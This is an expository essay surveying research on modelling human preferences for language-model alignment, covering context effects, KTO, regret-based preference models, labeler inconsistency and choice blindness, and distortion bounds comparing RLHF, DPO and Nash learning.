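Seshadri, Peysakhovich and Ugander (2019), in *Discovering Context Effects from Raw Choice Data*, propose a context-dependent random utility model. Each option $z$ in the set raises or lowers the utility of another option $x$ by an amount $u_{xz}$, and the chance of picking $x$ from the set $S$ is

$$P(x \mid S) = \frac{\exp\big(\sum_{z \in S\setminus x} u_{xz}\big)}{\sum_{y \in S}\exp\big(\sum_{z \in S\setminus y} u_{yz}\big)}.$$

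We can reproduce the decoy example by assuming that the short and detailed answers have no effect on each other. The decoy adds 0.46 to the detailed answer and nothing to the short one. The decoy loses 0.50 because of the short answer and 2.44 because of the detailed one. These values give the shares in the last row of the table.

With only two options, the formula becomes $\sigma(u_{xz} - u_{zx})$, so pairwise choices reveal only the difference between two effects. If we add 1 to both the decoy's effect on the detailed answer and the detailed answer's effect on the decoy, every pairwise percentage stays the same. But when all three options are offered, their shares change from 38%, 60% and 2% to 18%, 79% and 3%. Collecting more pairwise data therefore can't show which version is right.

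Seshadri and colleagues prove that choices from sets of any single size have this problem, so always asking for the best of four doesn't solve it. Choices from every pair and every trio among ten responses would be enough. For that many responses, the model has 89 free parameters, compared with nine for Luce's rule and 4,097 for a model that allows any effect.

A language model constantly produces new responses, so a table of effects between known options is of limited use. Tomlinson and Benson instead let the average features of the options offered change how much each feature matters. In one of their examples, a diner choosing among expensive restaurants cares more about the wine and less about fast service. In hotel bookings, they found that people picked more expensive hotels when the options had higher star ratings, though this correlation may have other causes. The two papers tested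 their models on choices like these, not on responses from language models.

### Gains and losses from a reference point

Prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky developed to explain choices between gambles, says that people judge a result by comparing it with a reference point. For a gain or loss of size $d$, their 1992 version gives a perceived value of

$$d^{\alpha}\ \text{for a gain}, \qquad -\lambda d^{\alpha}\ \text{for a loss},$$

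with median estimates of $\alpha = 0.88$ and $\lambda = 2.25$. Losing $100 therefore hurts 2.25 times as much as winning $100 pleases.

Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, turn this idea into a training objective called Kahneman-Tversky optimisation. Each training example is a single response labelled desirable or undesirable. A developer who has only comparisons can label each winner desirable and each loser undesirable. The loss is

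$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{KTO}} = \mathbb{E}\big[\lambda_y - v(x,y)\big], \qquad
v(x,y) = \begin{cases}\lambda_D\,\sigma\big(\beta(r - z_0)\big) & \text{if } y \text{ is desirable}\\ \lambda_U\,\sigma\big(\beta(z_0 - r)\big) & \text{if } y \text{ is undesirable,}\end{cases}$$

where $r = \log(\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x))$, and $\lambda_y$ is $\lambda_D$ or $\lambda_U$ depending on the label. The reference point $z_0$ is the KL divergence between the current policy and the reference policy, which training estimates roughly and holds fixed during each update. A desirable response counts as a gain only if its log-probability has risen by more than $z_0$. The logistic function replaces the original curve because it is easier to optimise, and it flattens at both ends, so a response that the policy already strongly favours or disfavours has little further influence. The default setting is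 $\lambda_D = \lambda_U = 1$, which removes loss aversion, the best-known part of prospect theory.

Ethayarajh and colleagues compare KTO with DPO when people contradict each other. Suppose a share $p$ of people, more than half, prefer response $a$ to response $b$, and no other responses exist. DPO's optimum still favours $b$ if

$$p^{1/\beta}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(a) < (1-p)^{1/\beta}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(b).$$

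With a 60 to 40 split and $\beta = 0.1$, this happens only if the reference policy gives $b$ more than 58 times as often as $a$. With a 51 to 49 split, 1.5 times is enough. KTO with equal loss weights, by contrast, raises the odds of the majority's response at every update. The derivative of its loss with respect to $\log(\pi(a)/\pi(b))$ is

$$-\beta\lambda\,(2p-1)\,\big[\pi(b)\,s_a + \pi(a)\,s_b\big],$$

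where $\lambda$ is the common loss weight, and $s_a$ and $s_b$ are slopes of the logistic function and always positive.

The theorem gives only the direction of each update, but the formula also suggests where training leads. The derivative is never zero while both responses have some probability, so with small enough steps and unlimited training, the policy would eventually always give $a$, even if preferences split only 51 to 49 in its favor. DPO would stop at odds that depend on $\beta$ and the reference policy. Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge that siding with the majority in this way conflicts with many theories of fairness.

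The theorem doesn't cover the three-group example, which has three responses. If all pairs are equally common and the reference policy gives each response the same probability, KTO's first update raises B the most, raises A less, and lowers C, in line with their Borda scores.

KTO often did better than DPO in experiments. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on UltraFeedback solved 53.5% of a set of school mathematics problems with KTO and 40.0% with DPO. In 214 comparisons for each method, human judges preferred the KTO model's answers to the dataset's own 72.9% of the time, and the DPO model's 62.1% of the time. These results show that KTO's loss works well for training, but they are weak evidence that people judge text as prospect theory describes. Ethayarajh and colleagues say that the theory's curve for money is almost certainly wrong for text.

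### Judging the decision or the outcome

When a task takes many steps, people often compare short clips of an agent's behaviour. Developers usually assume that people prefer the clip with the larger total reward, known as its partial return. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people instead judge how far each clip departs from the best course of action. For a clip $g$,

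$$\text{regret}(g) = \sum_t \big[V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t, a_t)\big], \qquad P(g \succ g') = \sigma\big(\text{regret}(g') - \text{regret}(g)\big).$$

Here $V^*(s_t)$ is the highest total reward the agent can expect from situation $s_t$, and $Q^*(s_t,a_t)$ is what it can expect if it takes action $a_t$ and then acts as well as possible. The best action has zero regret even if it turns out badly.

Suppose an agent can decline a bet and get nothing, or take it and either win 11 or lose 10 with equal chance. Taking the bet is worth 0.5 on average, so declining has a regret of 0.5 and taking it has none. People who judge the decision rather than its outcome are indifferent between a won bet and a lost one, and prefer both to declining. A developer who fits partial return to their choices would conclude that losing 10 should get the same reward as winning 11, and 0.5 more than getting nothing. If the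 chance of winning later drops to 10%, an agent trained on this reward keeps betting and loses 7.9 on average. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) describes this error, in which the developer treats the fitted numbers as the value of the outcomes when they measure how good each decision was under the old odds.

Even when people judge by partial return, their choices may not contain enough information to recover the best behaviour. If they always prefer the larger total, they rank winning above declining and declining above losing whether a win pays 11 or 9, but the bet is worth taking only at 11. In another of Knox and colleagues' examples, an agent gets −1 for every step until it reaches a goal. Changing this to +1 leaves the difference in partial return between any two clips of equal length unchanged, but the agent would avoid the goal forever.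 Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited choices based on regret always contain enough information to recover the best behaviour.

They also compared the models on 1,812 choices by 50 people who had learned the rewards in a delivery game. The average logistic loss was 0.57 for regret and 0.62 for partial return, compared with 0.69 for a model that always predicts 50%. Regret fits better, though neither model predicts the choices especially well.

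The two models make the same prediction about two complete answers to one prompt if nothing happens afterwards. The difference between the models matters for language models that carry out long tasks. If an agent deletes files without a backup and happens to lose nothing important, a labeler could reward the outcome or penalise the decision.

A developer can also keep the model and try to get people to choose as it assumes. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) tested several ways to do this in simple games whose rewards the participants had learned.

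| Change | People per group | Closer to partial return? | Closer to regret? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Display the relevant total for each path | 39 to 43 | Yes | Yes |
| Teach people to calculate it | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Teach it in one game and test in another | 10 | Yes | No |
| Change only the question | 9 | Slightly | No clear effect |

Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" instead of "Which path do you prefer?" had a slight effect. In a game with random events, a question meant to direct attention to expected outcomes instead moved choices significantly towards regret.

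Closer agreement with the model didn't always produce a better reward. After people learned to calculate partial return, the reward fitted to their choices performed worse than one fitted to untrained people's choices. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to the information that partial return leaves out. The groups were also small. Teaching people to score a language model's answer would be harder because nobody knows the true reward.

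### How much of an answer comes from the question?

If instructions can change people's choices while the rewards stay the same, some of what labelers report may depend on how the question is asked. In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that developers should check for this effect before deciding how to combine people's answers. A labeler may have no opinion and answer anyway, which survey researchers call a non-attitude. Others form an opinion on the spot from whatever seems important, or misunderstand the task.

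The evidence comes from two datasets of ratings, PRISM and PluriHarms. In PRISM, the same person's scores for nearly identical material differed by at least 15 points out of 100 in 19.9% of 683 pairs. One person scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. In PluriHarms, people rated how harmful prompts were. When two prompts meant the same thing, 70.8% of the rating pairs were within 15 points and 16.7% were more than 30 points apart. One person rated a request for help disabling a nuclear reactor's safety systems at 100 and a reworded version at 0.

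Ghafouri and colleagues also classified 44 inconsistent ratings of identical material in PRISM and judged 25 of them (57%) to be non-attitudes. They had selected these cases for being inconsistent, so the 57% doesn't apply to ratings in general. Their overall rate of inconsistency for PluriHarms, 36%, is hard to interpret because in four of the seven prompt pairs, one prompt was more harmful than the other, and their scores should have differed somewhat. Scores on a 100-point scale may also vary more than choices between two responses, which most of the objectives in earlier sections use.

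Ghafouri and colleagues' most worrying result is that raters' inconsistency was linked to the scores they gave. In PluriHarms, the less consistent half of the raters gave harm scores 13.2 points lower on average, and removing highly inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts. The scale could partly explain this link, since someone who rates almost everything near 100 has little room to be inconsistent. The researchers say it is still unknown whether removing highly inconsistent raters produces a better reward model.

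*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested whether people notice when their choice is switched. Fifty people chose between pairs of chatbot responses, then explained each choice on a separate page. For four of each person's choices, that page presented the rejected response as the one they had picked. People failed to notice 91% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 missed all four. One person had picked an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star, then praised the rejected response for its accuracy, although it wrongly called Lucifer a planet.

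This is strong evidence that an explanation written afterwards doesn't confirm a choice. It doesn't show that 91% of preference labels are wrong, because the usual procedure records the first choice without swapping it. The participants also couldn't see both responses when they wrote their explanations, and 40% of them showed some awareness of the swaps at some point in the study. A researcher would have to ask the same question again to find out how stable the original choices were.

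Wu trained reward models on data with some labels randomly reversed. Reversing 10% of the labels reduced one model's accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points. Reversing about 16% halved that model's average score gap between chosen and rejected responses, while a larger model's gap halved at about 33%. Reversing the 30% of pairs with the narrowest gaps almost destroyed the signal. People are probably least certain about such pairs, so these errors may be more realistic than random ones.

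### Do richer models just fit the artefact?

If the wording or layout of a question affects people's answers, a more flexible model of choice might learn those effects more accurately. Whether this happens depends on the kind of error, as the three-group example shows. Suppose one answer in five comes from someone with no opinion, who either chooses at random or picks the longer response. A is the longest response and B the shortest. The last two columns show the response with the highest Bradley-Terry score when all pairs are equally common, and the Nash policy without a KL penalty.

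| Answers without an opinion | A over B | B over C | C over A | Bradley-Terry | Nash: A, B, C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65% | 75% | 60% | B | 50%, 20%, 30% |
| One in five, by coin toss | 62% | 70% | 58% | B | 50%, 20%, 30% |
| One in five, picks the longer | 72% | 60% | 48% | A | 100%, 0%, 0% |

When some choices are coin tosses, every majority's margin shrinks by the same proportion, so neither result changes. Preference matching would change, because it depends on the size of each margin. If those choices go to the longer response instead, A becomes a Condorcet winner and both methods choose it. Bradley-Terry is also vulnerable to this bias, because a single score per response can easily represent a general preference for length. Wu found something similar in reward models, where the correlation between score and length rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.39 when half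 the labels were reversed.

The objection is more serious for models with many free parameters. Seshadri and colleagues simulated choices that followed Luce's rule and tested whether a more flexible model appeared to fit significantly better. At the 5% level, their context model produced false positives slightly less than 5% of the time, while the model that allows any effect produced far too many. Their model can therefore detect common effects without producing many false positives, provided the data include choice sets of different sizes.

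A richer model can help a developer remove an artefact if the dataset records its cause. For example, if the dataset lists which options each person saw, the developer can estimate a decoy's effect and leave it out of the reward. But the developer still has to decide which effects to remove, because statistics alone can't determine that. If a labeler picks one reply about a medicine as more helpful and another as safer, the two choices answer different, legitimate questions. A labeler who picks whichever reply comes first is not expressing a preference about helpfulness or safety.

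Ghafouri and colleagues therefore argue that a better noise model isn't enough. They would exclude non-attitudes, rewrite questions that produce unstable answers, and keep real disagreements. Their signs of a real preference include giving the same answer later and to equivalent wordings of the question. Response times could also help. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (Sun, Xu and Wei, 2026) uses them to estimate how strong a preference is, but its model still assumes that each type of person follows Bradley-Terry, so it wouldn't detect a decoy.

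### Are preferences the right target?

Some critics think even stable preferences are the wrong target for alignment. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) reject the assumptions that preferences adequately represent human values and that satisfying them makes an AI system safe. They propose that a system should follow standards suited to its social role, such as general-purpose assistant, and that everyone with a stake in the system should negotiate those standards.

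Their argument also offers a different reading of preference data. As *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) summarises it, a labeler who compares two responses judges which is the better example of its kind, rather than reporting what the eventual user wants. Someone who picks the better of two answers about tenancy law may not rent a home or care about the result. On this reading, labelers who disagree may be applying different standards, so a developer should first check whether the instructions were clear. A policy that reproduces the spread of their answers could also reproduce their confusion about the instructions.

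The best reply is that agreeing on standards brings back the problem of combining preferences. People will disagree about how cautious an assistant should be, and majority preferences among three proposed standards could form a cycle as easily as those among three responses. Even after people agree on a standard, judges can disagree about which response meets it better. A developer could train on their judgments with any of the objectives described so far.

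This reply shows that developers who have standards still need methods for combining judgments, but much of the criticism still stands. A developer with a standard of accuracy can reject a wrong answer even if most labelers prefer it, while any objective that relies only on labelers' choices would count their preference in the answer's favour. For choices of taste, there may be no standard beyond what the user likes.

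## Which objective leaves a divided population best off?

If a question of taste has no standard beyond what people like, we can judge a training objective by how much people like the resulting answers. The simplest measure is average utility, the population average of how much each person values a response on a scale from 0 to 1. Preference datasets record people's choices, from which these utilities can be only partly inferred.

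### Equal percentages, unequal stakes

Suppose three people compare responses A and B. The table shows how much they value each one in two different populations.

| Population | Response | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild majority | A | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.40 |
| Mild majority | B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Strong majority | A | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.83 |
| Strong majority | B | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.20 |

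Two of the three people choose A in both populations, but B has the higher average in one and A in the other.

People who sometimes waver reveal more, because they waver less when they care more. Suppose each person $i$ follows a Bradley-Terry model with their own utilities $u_i$:

$$P_i(y \succ y') = \sigma\big(\gamma\,(u_i(y) - u_i(y'))\big).$$

$\gamma$ measures how sharply people's choices respond to differences in utility. At $\gamma = \log 99$, or about 4.6, a person picks a response they value at 0 over one they value at 1 only 1% of the time. Many choices by one person would reveal the gaps between that person's utilities, but pooled choices don't reveal the average gap. A person with a gap of 0.1 picks their favourite 61% of the time. With a gap of 1, ten times as large, they pick it 99% of the time, which is only about four times as far from 50%. Halpern and colleagues explain that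 pooled choices would reveal average utility only if the probability of picking a response rose linearly with the utility gap.

Strong preferences therefore count for too little. Suppose one person in five values A at 1 and B at 0, while the other four value A at 0 and B at 0.109. The first person picks A 99% of the time and each of the other four picks B 62% of the time, so the preference probability is 50%. Yet A's average utility is 0.20 and B's is 0.087. If we swap the names of the responses, we get a second population in which B is better but the preference probability is still 50%.

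### The best possible guarantee

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure such losses by distortion, the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility a policy delivers. In the five-person case, always answering A is ideal for one population but gives the other an average utility of 0.087 when 0.20 is achievable, a ratio of 2.30. Tossing a coin gives both populations 0.144, a ratio of 1.39, which is the lowest worst-case ratio any policy can achieve across the two.

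More responses make the problem harder. Suppose there are 100, and one person in five values a single special response at 1 and the rest at 0. The other four value that response at 0 and each of the remaining 99 at 0.109. Every pair divides people evenly, so single comparisons contain no clue about which response is special. A rule that guesses finds it one time in a hundred, and the ratio is about 2.27. With more responses and a smaller minority, it approaches

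$$D(\gamma) = \frac{\gamma}{4\sigma(\gamma) - 2},$$

which is 2.34 at $\gamma = 4.6$ and close to $\gamma/2$ when $\gamma$ is large. Gölz and colleagues prove that no rule can guarantee a lower distortion if each person supplies one comparison. With several comparisons per person, a rule could look for patterns in each person's answers. But the limit still applies to any rule that gives a response that loses to all the others no more than an equal share of the probability. This includes Nash learning and the unpenalised Bradley-Terry policy.

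Nash learning achieves this limit exactly. The logistic curve is steepest in the middle, where its slope is $\gamma/4$, and even the largest possible gap moves a choice only $\sigma(\gamma) - \tfrac12$ away from 50%. It follows that, for any two policies with average utilities $U(\pi)$ and $U(\pi')$,

$$P(\pi \succ \pi') - \tfrac12 \;\le\; \frac{\gamma}{4}\,U(\pi) - \big(\sigma(\gamma) - \tfrac12\big)\,U(\pi').$$

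Let $\pi$ be the Nash policy and $\pi'$ the policy with the highest average utility. The Nash policy wins at least half the time against every opponent, including $\pi'$, so the left side can't be negative. At $\gamma = 4.6$ the right side is $1.149\,U(\pi) - 0.49\,U(\pi')$, so $U(\pi')$ is at most 2.34 times $U(\pi)$.

The proof doesn't depend on which pairs developers compare. It also works with a fixed limit on KL divergence from the reference policy, as long as we compare the Nash policy with the best policy under the same limit. Gölz and colleagues show that such a limit is equivalent to a KL penalty of some strength.

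### Why a Bradley-Terry fit can lose more

Without a KL penalty, standard RLHF always gives the response with the highest Borda score. That score compares two responses by how each does against the other responses in the data, so the same distortion can enter the comparison twice.

In Gölz and colleagues' example, almost all comparisons involve one common response. A second response narrowly beats it and gets the top score, although the common response has 2.34 times the second's average utility at $\gamma = 4.6$. A third response only ties with the common one but has 1.34 times the common one's average utility. The policy could therefore deliver about 3.15 times as much average utility as it does. The next table gives the bounds from Gölz and colleagues' formulas for three levels of sharpness.

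| Sharpness, $\gamma$ | Picks a response valued at 0 over one valued at 1 | Nash learning | Unpenalised Bradley-Terry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12% of the time | 1.31 | Between 1.45 and 1.72 |
| 4.6 | 1% | 2.34 | Between 3.15 and 5.50 |
| 10 | 0.005% | 5.00 | Between 8.03 and 25.0 |

As choices become very sharp, the lower bound for Bradley-Terry approaches twice the figure for Nash learning.

A KL limit can make the loss much larger. Consider this population, again with $\gamma = 4.6$:

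| Response | Value to 4% of people | Value to 96% of people | Average | Wins against C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.2 | 0.19 | 4.4% |
| B | 1 | 0 | 0.04 | 4.9% |
| C | 0 | 1 | 0.96 | – |

Suppose C makes up 98% of the comparison data, and A and B 1% each. B then has a higher Borda score than A, because the few people who strongly prefer B make it win slightly more comparisons with C than A does. C scores highest, but if the reference policy almost never produces it, the KL limit leaves only a choice between A and B. RLHF then moves towards B, although A's average utility is 4.8 times B's. Nash learning moves towards A, because A wins 69% of its comparisons with B.

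When choices are sharper, everyone else picks A or B over C even less often, so a smaller group of devotees can put B ahead. Gölz and colleagues prove that the ratio in such cases can grow exponentially with $\gamma$.

If developers don't draw the two responses in a pair independently, the distortion of RLHF has no upper limit. For example, each step in a long chain of responses might take everything from one person and give everybody else slightly more. Each step can win a narrow majority of choices even when the gains add up to less than the loss. If developers compare almost only neighbouring responses, the fitted scores rise along the chain while average utility falls towards zero.

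DPO has the same problems. Gölz and colleagues show that its equivalence to RLHF still holds when people disagree.

### How likely are the worst cases?

The exponential result depends on a mismatch between the comparison data and the reference policy. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* measures this mismatch by $M$, a bound on the logarithm of the ratio between a response's probability in the data and its probability under the policy. If developers also clip extreme rewards, the distortion of RLHF is roughly proportional to $\gamma M$ over a representative range of penalties. When the data come from the reference policy itself, the distortion is proportional to $\gamma$, as it is for Nash learning, though the constant may be larger for RLHF.

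The two results are consistent because Gölz and colleagues' proof uses an enormous mismatch. It gives the popular response a reference probability of at most $e^{-2e^{\gamma}}$, which is about 1 in $10^{86}$ at $\gamma = 4.6$. Although a particular long text can be that improbable, a whole type of answer usually isn't. Developers who collect comparisons of their own model's responses will probably avoid this failure in most cases, but those who reuse a public dataset of other models' responses are less protected.

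The worst-case bounds also don't determine which method does better on a particular population. The three-group example shows this, although its members' choices never vary and so fall outside Gölz and colleagues' model. In the top row, everyone values their first, second and third choices at 1, 0.5 and 0. In the bottom row, the third group's values are 1, 0.1 and 0, and everyone else's are 0.2, 0.1 and 0.

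| Strength of preference | A | B | C | Nash policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal in all groups | 0.525 | 0.55 | 0.425 | 0.50 |
| Stronger in the third group | 0.105 | 0.11 | 0.285 | 0.16 |

When all pairs are equally common and there is no penalty, Bradley-Terry always gives B. In the top row, that is the best policy, and Nash learning delivers 9% less. In the bottom row, the best response is C, and Nash learning does better than always giving B.

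Sometimes both methods choose the same mediocre compromise. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* gives an example in which a third of people value a long summary at 4, a medium one at 1 and a short one at 0. Another third have the reverse preferences, and the rest value the medium summary at 1 and the others at 0. With a sharpness of 1 on this scale, the medium summary wins 50.3% of comparisons against each of the others. Without a penalty, both methods would always give the medium summary, for an average utility of 1, while always giving either of the others would average 1.33.

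Typical losses are hard to measure without knowing people's utilities, so the same paper estimated utilities from Pew Research Center surveys, treating each answer option as a response. In 306 of 1,519 questions, changing how often each option appeared in comparisons could change the Borda ranking, and in 136 it changed the top option. These figures show how often sampling could affect the ranking, but not how much utility people would lose.

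### Recovering the average

Knowing more about who made each choice can remove the distortion. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* suggests asking one person of each type about every pair and keeping only the unanimous answers. If the choices are independent and follow Bradley-Terry, the odds of a unanimous vote for one response are the product of the individual odds, so the log-odds are $\gamma$ times the sum of the utility gaps. In the five-person case, unanimous votes for A are 13 times as common as unanimous votes for B, which correctly identifies A as the better response.

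However, only about 2% of those panels would be unanimous. The paper proves that with more than three types, no loss of this general form can both recover the best policy and use the disagreements. In a test on Llama-3-8B, three simulated types preferred long, short or medium-length text. Training on unanimous labels raised a reward model's agreement with the true average from 89.6% to 93.9% of test pairs, and DPO's from 67.4% to 71.7%. Each unanimous label took repeated rounds of asking, so the method used more labels per pair.

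Under stronger assumptions, one comparison per person can be enough. In the linear model of Ge and colleagues, such comparisons reveal the population's average weights, and multiplying these by a response's features gives its average utility. But the model assumes that everyone's weight vector has the same length, which rules out much of the difference in intensity that causes the problem in the five-person case.

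### When the average is the wrong goal

A high average can still leave some people badly served. Suppose five people always choose the response they value more:

| Response | Value to three people | Value to two people | Average | Worst-off person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0 | 0.36 | 0 |
| B | 0.3 | 1 | 0.58 | 0.3 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.5 |

Three of the five people prefer A to each alternative, so majority rule picks A, and Nash learning without a penalty always does too. B has the highest average utility. The rule behind MaxMin-RLHF, which protects the worst-off group, picks C. If the same people chose with a sharpness of 4.6, B would narrowly beat both A and C, because the three who prefer A would waver more often than the two who care most.

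Other objectives compromise between these criteria. Ge and colleagues consider subtracting $\alpha$ times the standard deviation of people's utilities from the average. In the table, C overtakes B once $\alpha$ exceeds 0.23. Nash welfare, which is the product of everyone's utilities and is distinct from Nash learning, narrowly favours C. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) treats maximising the average, limiting harm and several other goals as different optimisation problems over the same set of possible effects on people, but a developer still has to choose among these goals.

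One argument for the average is that it requires less information. Adding a constant to one group's scores doesn't change the comparisons or which response has the highest average, but it changed the MaxMin policy in the earlier example. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* proves that, under some technical conditions, only weighted sums of people's rewards avoid this ambiguity. It also acknowledges that policymakers may have good reasons to give disadvantaged people more weight.

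Even averaging people's utilities requires a common scale. Gölz and colleagues assume that everyone's utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that everyone has the same sharpness. But a careful labeler with mild preferences can make the same choices as a careless one with strong preferences, and the model would treat the two as caring equally. The upper limit of 1 also restricts how much anyone can have at stake, including a student whose education depends on hearing about a grant. The ratio also depends on where zero lies. Adding 0.5 to every utility in the five-person case reduces the ratio from 2.30 to 1.19 without changing anyone's preferences.

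Distortion also compares a policy only with the best policy that gives everyone the same distribution of answers. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) points out that chatbots with user accounts can use saved instructions and memories to answer people differently. In the three-group example with equally strong preferences, the highest average a shared policy can reach is 0.55, by always giving B. A model that recognised each person's group could raise the average to 1.
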